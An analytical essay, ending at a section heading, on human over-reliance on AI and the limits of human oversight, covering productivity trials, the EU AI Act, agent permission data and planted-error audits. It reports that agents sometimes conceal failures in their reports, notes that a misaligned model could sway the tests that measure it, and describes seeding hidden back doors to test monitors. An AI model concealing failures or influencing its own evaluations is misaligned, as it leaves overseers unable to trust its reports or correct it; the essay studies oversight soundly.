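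A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 48. Such a mistake is hard to correct from experience, because a programmer fixes a given bug only once, so neither she nor her manager finds out how long it would have taken without AI.

At least some of the developers went on using AI. When METR invited the original group to a second experiment, one was torn between wanting to help and not wanting to give up AI. The experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI made tasks 18 percent faster for the returning developers and 4 percent faster for the new ones, but both estimates are also compatible with a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

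METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

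A developer who kept using AI after the first trial may have been wrong about the time it saved in early 2025 and right a year later. It is also getting harder to find out whether AI saves time. The newest pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has no group working without AI. Participants used one of two Anthropic models, and those with the newer one needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older one achieved in eight. This shows that the newer model is better, but not how well people would do without AI.

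In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI had made them three times as fast. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they had the result of the 2025 trial in mind. Nobody measured whether they also used AI differently.

### Reviewing more than before

Where AI does speed up writing, someone still has to check what it writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code but did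 not release correspondingly more software.

If a reviewer has ten hours a week for reviews and AI raises the number of changes she must review from 20 to 40, her time for each change falls from 30 minutes to 15, however well she understands the AI's flaws. If her manager set the schedule assuming that everyone uses AI, she can't get the 30 minutes back by writing her own code by hand, because her colleagues will keep sending her code to review.

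That is a plausible account of how workload produces overreliance, but the Faros figures don't establish it. They don't show what managers assumed when they set schedules, and the growth in review time suggests that many reviewers didn't approve the extra code without checking it. The increase in bugs could come from worse code, hurried reviews or both.

### Using AI without choosing to

Professionals can also rely on AI without deciding to, because it is built into software they already use. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an invented precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation of how the case got into her argument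 "unsatisfactory".

A lawyer who opens a chatbot has chosen to use AI, but one who types a case name into a search engine is doing what she did for years before AI answers appeared above the results. Any warnings she has heard about AI may not come to mind. This is one incident, and the Guardian's account of the source is not a court finding. But AI in search is hard to avoid. METR's first trial let developers use search engines even in the condition without AI, although some of those engines use AI.

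### AI researchers and their own tools

AI researchers know better than most people that language models invent references, yet such references appear in their own papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing and found that nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. Half of these were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, where more than 100 had passed review for the main programme or its companion volume.

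Those 300 papers are a small share of the thousands at these conferences, and readers can't tell from a false reference who added it or why. One author may have used a chatbot to fill in the bibliography while the others assumed someone had checked it.

A much larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), found a similar rise across the sciences. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Invented references were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small and early-career teams. Small teams, like lawyers practising alone, have fewer people to notice a mistake, but their members may also be less experienced or under more pressure to publish. The audit doesn't separate these explanations.

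Companies that build AI models also use them in their own research, including to test new models. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's abilities and safety) disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the software for evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company itself acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its makers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it.

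Anthropic's research would probably slow considerably if its staff stopped using AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

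A laboratory that gave up such an advantage could expect its rivals to overtake it. This is a reasonable explanation for why laboratories rely on models whose faults they know, and Anthropic's public statements fit it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the whole industry to slow down. Companies may also rely on their models because they judge the risk to be small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

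There is better evidence that competition limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that every AI tool they tested had looked impressive when evaluated alone, which put considerable pressure on organisations to deploy it. In one of their experiments, 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how concerned they were about intensive-care patients. They did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when its predictions were most misleading. A hospital choosing tools for its nurses would not learn of the second result from the AI's accuracy alone.

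### Does relying on AI erode skills?

People who lose the ability to work without a tool are better off relying on it, even when they know its faults. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who rarely control a plant by hand would lose the skill to do it. The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous.

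Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among patients they examined without AI. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

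Critics pointed out that other things had changed too. Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The patients may also have differed.

The results with AI give some support to the critics. In the second period, doctors using AI found growths in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had built up over more than 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, a habit that might be easier to reverse. For now, deskilling is a plausible reason for continued reliance,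 but the colonoscopy study can't separate its effects from those of a heavier workload.

### Who takes the blame

An employer has less reason to give people time for checking if someone else bears the consequences of errors. *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how a court can divide responsibility. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyers who had filed the brief admitted using AI without verifying the citations. They submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

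Brinsa also reports that the lawyer responsible chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm. That may well have been fair, since he had ignored the firm's precautions. But if courts usually do the same, firms will keep much of the benefit of faster work while individual lawyers bear the penalties, which is a version of the gap between private and social cost. Those penalties could also make lawyers check AI output more, so blaming individuals doesn't necessarily increase reliance.

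Members of the public also seem to hold errors against the human, at least when the AI makes none. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being a patient while they watched a video of a technician doing an ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician worked with a reference book, an AI he could consult, or an AI that monitored him continuously. In some videos he made two mistakes but corrected them using the book or the AI, so the scan always succeeded.

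The researchers combined these results with data from 157 people in a similar experiment on academic advising. The expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including trust and willingness to use him again, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The AI was always right, so people had no reason to trust it less, and the result does not show that they blame a human for an AI's errors. The researchers also did not test whether the drop was larger for the human than for the AI.

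In the ultrasound experiment, viewers rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on average when the AI monitored him automatically, 4.99 when he had to ask for its help and 4.61 when he used the book. Academic advisers got no such benefit from AI. If real patients react as these viewers did, a technician who doubts the AI may still have a reason to use it, because she would look more expert under constant AI monitoring than when looking things up herself.

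## What do oversight rules assume about informed overseers, and does it hold?

When an AI system makes a mistake, the person who was supposed to catch it often gets the blame. Some laws now require such a person. These laws are based on the assumption that an overseer who knows the system can fail will stop its errors. To stop an error, the overseer has to pay attention to the output, suspect that it is wrong, check it, and override it.

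Suppose an overseer pays proper attention to 60 percent of wrong outputs and suspects 80 percent of those. She checks 90 percent of the outputs she suspects and overrides 90 percent of those she checks. These figures are invented, but none looks alarming. Her catch rate, the share of errors she stops, is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 39 percent.

Telling the overseer about the system's flaws mainly makes her more suspicious of its outputs. If it made her suspect every wrong output she attended to, her catch rate would rise to 49 percent. If she instead attended to every output but was no more suspicious than before, it would rise to 65 percent. A rule that focuses on what overseers know may therefore fail to address inattention, the biggest source of missed errors.

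### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate should raise the total to 63 percent, because both would miss an error only 0.61 × 0.61, or 37 percent, of the time. But this assumes the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. Two people reviewing the same AI output are rarely that independent, because whatever misled the first will often mislead the second.

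Suppose half of the system's errors are fairly obvious, and each reviewer catches 78 percent of them. The other half are so convincing that nobody catches any. Each reviewer still catches 39 percent of all errors, but the two together catch only 48 percent. The second reviewer may also look less carefully because she knows someone else has already reviewed the output. In the flight simulator, having a co-pilot made no significant difference.

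The EU's AI Act requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification prevents one person from just countersigning the other's decision. But both still start from the system's match, and both may be fooled if the suspect looks very like the person in the photograph.

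### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight mainly in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, hiring and asylum decisions. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

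Article 14 requires that overseers be given information and also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the compliance burden partly to delays in the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply.

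The same amendments weakened a broader duty to educate staff about AI. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now only have to take measures to help staff develop it. Since general lessons about AI have had little effect in experiments, this change may not affect catch rates much.

### Is awareness something a law can require?

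Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the requirement to remain aware of automation bias is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their first criticism is that Article 14 places the duty on providers, who control the interface and the instructions, although automation bias also depends on workload, training and accountability, which the deployer controls. For example, even if a provider puts a clear warning on every screen, hospital staff may not have time to act on it if the hospital gives them 20 seconds per case.

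Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly implies a duty to address automation bias too. But the article doesn't mention the bias, so a deployer could dispute that reading.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty by only telling overseers that the bias exists. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

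The stronger reading would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and automation bias can't be proved from one bad decision. An overseer who approved an unfair rejection may have deferred to the system, or may have looked carefully and agreed with it. Establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-running a workplace's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine what overseers had been told or check time stamps for suspiciously quick approvals.

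Sometimes even the right decision is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system selects 30 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men. The provider's test is that no group's selection rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's, and the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An overseer who lets the result stand has ignored that test, but EU discrimination law doesn't depend on it. A court would have to decide whether the result was unfair before it could ask whether automation bias had kept the overseer from noticing.

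The Act does not mention the corresponding danger that overseers will reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as people remain in control. But when an overseer wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person is no better off than if the system had made the mistake.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, by contrast, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are warranted. The rule concerns whether she checked, so a court doesn't have to decide whether she knew she tended to trust a chatbot. If a cited case doesn't exist, it is also easy to show that nobody looked it up properly.

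That clarity requires a definite fact to check, which overseers of hiring or asylum systems often lack. Some lawyers still file invented cases despite a clear duty to check, although nobody knows how many more there would be without that duty.

### Does a warning produce a competent overseer?

Vicente and Matute tested something close to what Article 14 describes. Participants classified images of tissue from fictional patients with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They could do the task well unaided, and the errors were noticeable. In one experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the statements are equivalent. In another, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped.

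Warnings worked better here than in most of the earlier experiments, perhaps because the errors were easy to see once someone looked. The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group who had the warning but no AI. Even with the warning, people who used the AI made more errors than people who worked alone.

The warning therefore reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Even if the participants had been real doctors, this wouldn't mean their employers should have removed the AI. An AI adds little to a task people already do well, and a useful one could improve decisions overall while still leading people into some errors. But a regulator couldn't conclude from a warning's success that the people who read it were now adequate overseers.

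### Teachers who let a harsh mark stand

Overseers can fail to override the output even when the earlier steps are easy. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to each review the mark on one piece of student work. The mark was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm.

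A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Anyone who read it could work out the fair mark, so the teachers didn't need to find an error hidden in an essay.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought an algorithm had given the harsh one, and 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had. That is a gap of about 14 percent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

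The wrong mark itself may have had a larger effect than the label. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers on average corrected only about half of the error when it was too harsh, whoever had supposedly suggested it, and even less when it was too lenient. However, no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining gap may reflect teachers' own views about how generous to be.

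Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm because they saw it as able and responsible. This explanation is doubtful, because the researchers collected the teachers' ratings of the algorithm after the teachers had finished marking, and they report that teachers rated it as less able than a human colleague in both situations. If those ratings are right, the teachers thought less of the algorithm and still left more of its harsh error in place, much as the flight-simulator students followed an aid they underrated.

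Familiarity with technology didn't seem to protect teachers. The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly and no clear effect among the others, though the evidence that the two groups differed is weak. A high self-rating also reflects confidence with technology in general, not knowledge of how this grader failed.

The experiment's checklist made the error easier to find than it would usually be, but participants had little incentive to look for it because no real student would suffer from a wrong mark and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. A teacher who had to explain the mark to the student might have looked more closely.

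### Can human review make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on overseers. Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. As *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises it, low-level oversight creates compliance on paper and shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

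Suppose caseworkers get 5 percent of benefit decisions wrong, and an algorithm gets 10 percent wrong. An agency that would normally reject the algorithm adopts it because caseworkers will review its decisions. If they catch 39 percent of its errors, 6.1 percent of decisions will still be wrong. The review works as well as anyone could expect, but the promise of it has led the agency to leave claimants worse off than when caseworkers decided alone.

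If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the same review reduces errors from 10 percent to 6.1 percent. Green's argument therefore depends on what agencies would do if they couldn't point to a human overseer, which is hard to observe. The argument is most persuasive for systems that would be politically or legally impossible to run without an overseer, and weaker for a tool that has already outperformed the people it assists.

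A reviewer can also introduce errors by overriding correct decisions. Suppose the system gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches 39 percent of the errors corrects about two. If she also wrongly overrides 3 percent of the 95 correct decisions, she creates nearly three new errors. At that catch rate, her review reduces the total only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 2 percent of correct decisions, and this limit falls as the system becomes more accurate.

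There are still good reasons to keep human review that misses some errors. Stopping 39 percent of errors is worthwhile if each one could send someone to prison or make them lose their home. A low catch rate can also be enough to expose a recurring fault. If a system makes the same mistake in ten cases and each reviewer has an independent 39 percent chance of noticing it, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them will. Someone then has to collect the reports and investigate. The benefit largely disappears if every reviewer finds the mistake convincing, or if the first instance does irreversible damage.

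Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. Several of the Greek teachers objected to automated marking because it would not account for a student's illness or family circumstances. A person who hears an appeal can consider such facts, even if she would be poor at spotting wrong outputs in a long queue of mostly correct ones.

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among people as well as on one person's relationship with a machine. Professionals maintain their judgement partly by consulting colleagues, and a confident answer from an AI may make them less likely to ask. If Banks is right, the Act leaves out something important by focusing on the overseer and the screen. But the essay is an argument and doesn't measure how much consulting colleagues improves catch rates.

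European data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may address Green's worry about oversight that exists only formally. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at what had decisively determined the outcome, even where a person officially had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could make its overseers fully aware of automation bias and the law could still treat its decisions as automated.

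### Why AI agents are harder to oversee

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight concerns systems that give one answer at a time. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages, with little human direction, so its errors can do damage before there is any finished output to review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents hinders the people overseeing them. The user is trying to do her own work while judging whether each step is safe. To judge properly, she has to track the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what might follow from the next action. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it, and in a form suited to its own processing. It then interrupts her to ask permission,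 often without the context she needs to judge the request.

People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a problem. Agents also sometimes conceal failures in their reports, so a developer who reads only the report may have no reason to suspect a problem.

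The most detailed figures on approval come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code used to ask users for permission before many actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval worked badly.

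The 97 percent approval rate doesn't show that on its own. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent of them. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, since people can reject a plan because they want something else built.

An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

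The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. The decline over a session may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start. Even so, testers caught 13.6 percent of obviously dangerous commands, far below the 39 percent in the invented example.

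The results also show how little a second reviewer can add. The automated check blocked all but 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their judgements had been independent of the check. Presumably the commands that the check allowed also looked less dangerous to people.

### What changes with experience

People who use an agent more are more likely to approve its actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

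These users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be an improvement, since approving individual steps catches so little, or it may be complacency. The figures don't show which, because they don't include how many harmful actions either group missed.

Reviews of finished code show a similar pattern. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes an analysis of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. With longer use, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and reviewers' inline comments fell by 22 percent. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have needed fewer comments.

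Subject expertise further complicates oversight because experts give agents more to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so they were evidently using the agent well. But the people best able to recognise an error had about five times as much text to check after each instruction.

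Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skills and attention they need to judge it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still thin, and much of what they cite comes from other uses of AI. There is better evidence that overseers get worse during a session, which would be a problem even if they recovered fully overnight.

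Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make agents worse, though they don't show that this has happened. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth, confident summaries whether or not the work behind them is sound. This can happen without bad intent from anyone, and later users will then find errors harder to notice.

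Some of these problems might ease as agents become more reliable and better at explaining themselves. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people rarely engage closely with explanations, and that overseers are needed now, whatever future systems are like. More reliable agents would make fewer errors, but overseers would probably catch a smaller share of them, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

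Overseers can't solve the problem of speed by being more attentive. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work against them. If an agent takes 1,200 actions in a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all takes ten hours. The reviewer can slow the agent down to a human pace, which removes much of the reason for using it, or leave most of its actions unreviewed.

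## How can oversight work without depending on constant vigilance?

When an AI system produces more than anyone can review, an organisation has to choose what people look at and find out how much they miss. It can do both without expecting anyone to stay alert all day, but it first needs a way to tell whether human review helps.

### Two tests of success

An organisation can test its oversight by comparing the decisions people make with AI against those the AI makes alone and those people make without it. If people and AI together are no more accurate than the AI alone, the review takes time without improving accuracy. If they are less accurate than people working without AI, adopting the tool has made the organisation's decisions worse.

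Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Results varied so much between experiments that a hospital or bank can't assume the averages apply to it.

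A scheme can pass either test and fail the other. The first two rows below come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026). The paper analyses seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The third row shows the invented benefits agency, whose reviewers catch 39 percent of an algorithm's errors.

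| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI? | At least as good as people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | No | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit decisions (invented) | 95% | 90% | 93.9% | Yes | No |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected 66 percent of the AI's wrong answers, but they also replaced 20 percent of its right answers with wrong ones. Since the AI was right four times in five, they introduced more errors than they removed.

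Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest something closer to the opposite. Radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 46 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. In the three other studies where clinicians failed to beat the AI, they also stuck to a wrong answer more often than they accepted the AI's correct one. An organisation that measures only how often people catch the AI's errors would miss how often they reject its correct answers.

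Passing both tests is possible. The spinal X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists, but the trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied also passed both. They answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly, while someone who always knew which of a team's AI systems to pick would have got about three quarters right. The players evidently had knowledge that the AI systems lacked. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model, in which the most accurate choice may be the team, the person alone or the AI alone, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's.

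### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors get caught by planting known errors in the work. It can't calculate this from ordinary work, because nobody has a list of the errors that got through.

The best-documented example is threat image projection in airport security. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she looks at the bag again without the added image.

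*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats at one airport over four years and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also found more of the real items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with almost 50 percent higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overestimated how many real threats they would find.

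Some projected threats are easy to spot because they look wrong, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one image in six. It estimated that without the misaligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of projected threats instead of 11.7 percent. Flaws like these probably explain little of the gap between projected threats and covert tests.

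Scoring one person fairly takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones. By the end of the four years they studied, when screeners were finding about nine in ten seeded errors, the same rough separation took 189. The precision the researchers considered ideal for decisions about an individual's job would have required 728 in six months, more than any screener saw. Seeded errors are therefore much better for measuring a team than for disciplining one of its members.

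It is less clear how much the projections improve screening. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may just have learned to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group working without projections. The best evidence that planted targets help people find real ones still comes from laboratory experiments in which people search for letters.

American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes something similar for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. An assessor would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run tests like this on two companies'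 automated monitors, but according to the report, nobody has run or published one on the human reviewers.

Such a test should count an error as caught only if the final output is right, because noticing an error in a workplace doesn't help if it is left in place. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They marked 44 percent of the planted errors as wrong, and 10 percent of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 percent of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17 percent they revised when the AI was right. Some may not have needed to revise, if their own rating was already correct.

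### What fifty planted errors can show

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI-written case summaries, and its manager has mixed in another 50 that each contain a planted error. The reviewers catch 30 of the 50, or 60 percent. With only 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 72 percent.

The reviewers also find 12 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same 60 percent rate, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total, and the team missed about eight. With a catch rate of 72 percent the total would be about 17, and with 46 percent it would be about 26. The range widens to about 14 to 31 after allowing for chance, because reviewers with a 60 percent catch rate won't find exactly 60 percent of a small number of errors.

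This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the team will look better than it is. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of the seeded errors but only 40 percent of the real ones. The 12 real errors they found would then be 40 percent of 30, so they missed 18, rather than the eight estimated from the seeded errors.

How hard an error is to spot makes a large difference to whether AI reviewers catch it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors planted in scientific papers than of the subtle ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting something from the paper. People may well have trouble with omissions too,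 as the breast-screening readers did with unmarked cancers, so the manager should include omissions among the planted errors.

She could make the seeded errors more realistic by copying real errors from earlier work. But she can copy only errors that somebody noticed, so even these will probably be a little too easy to catch.

### Random audits

An audit avoids the problem of realism because the errors it finds are real. Someone takes a random sample of outputs, including ones that reviewers approved, and checks each against its source far more thoroughly than a reviewer has time to.

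The drawback is that a good tool makes few errors for an audit to find. In the example, 988 summaries remain after the reviewers have found 12 real errors. If eight of those summaries are wrong, an audit of 100 would find no errors about 43 percent of the time. If 18 are wrong, it would find none about 15 percent of the time. A clean audit would be some reassurance, but it could not rule out 18 errors.

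In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how many clean audits would justify not checking a tool at all. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one loses ten hours, so checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is that low, an organisation would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The drafts would also have to be of the same kind, and presumably from the same version of the tool.

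Overestimating a tool's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks a tool errs a tenth as often as it does can lose more than half an hour per task, including the time someone spends dealing with the errors she misses. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven minutes to needless checking. These figures depend on his assumptions about how people search for errors, but they suggest that an organisation with too few audits to estimate a tool's error rate should assume the higher plausible rate.

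Audits are more useful when auditors keep detailed records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample their systems' research output and record whether a person reviewed each sample, what was wrong with it, how serious the problem was and how long it took to find. These records would also show which kinds of output need more checking.

### Choosing what people check

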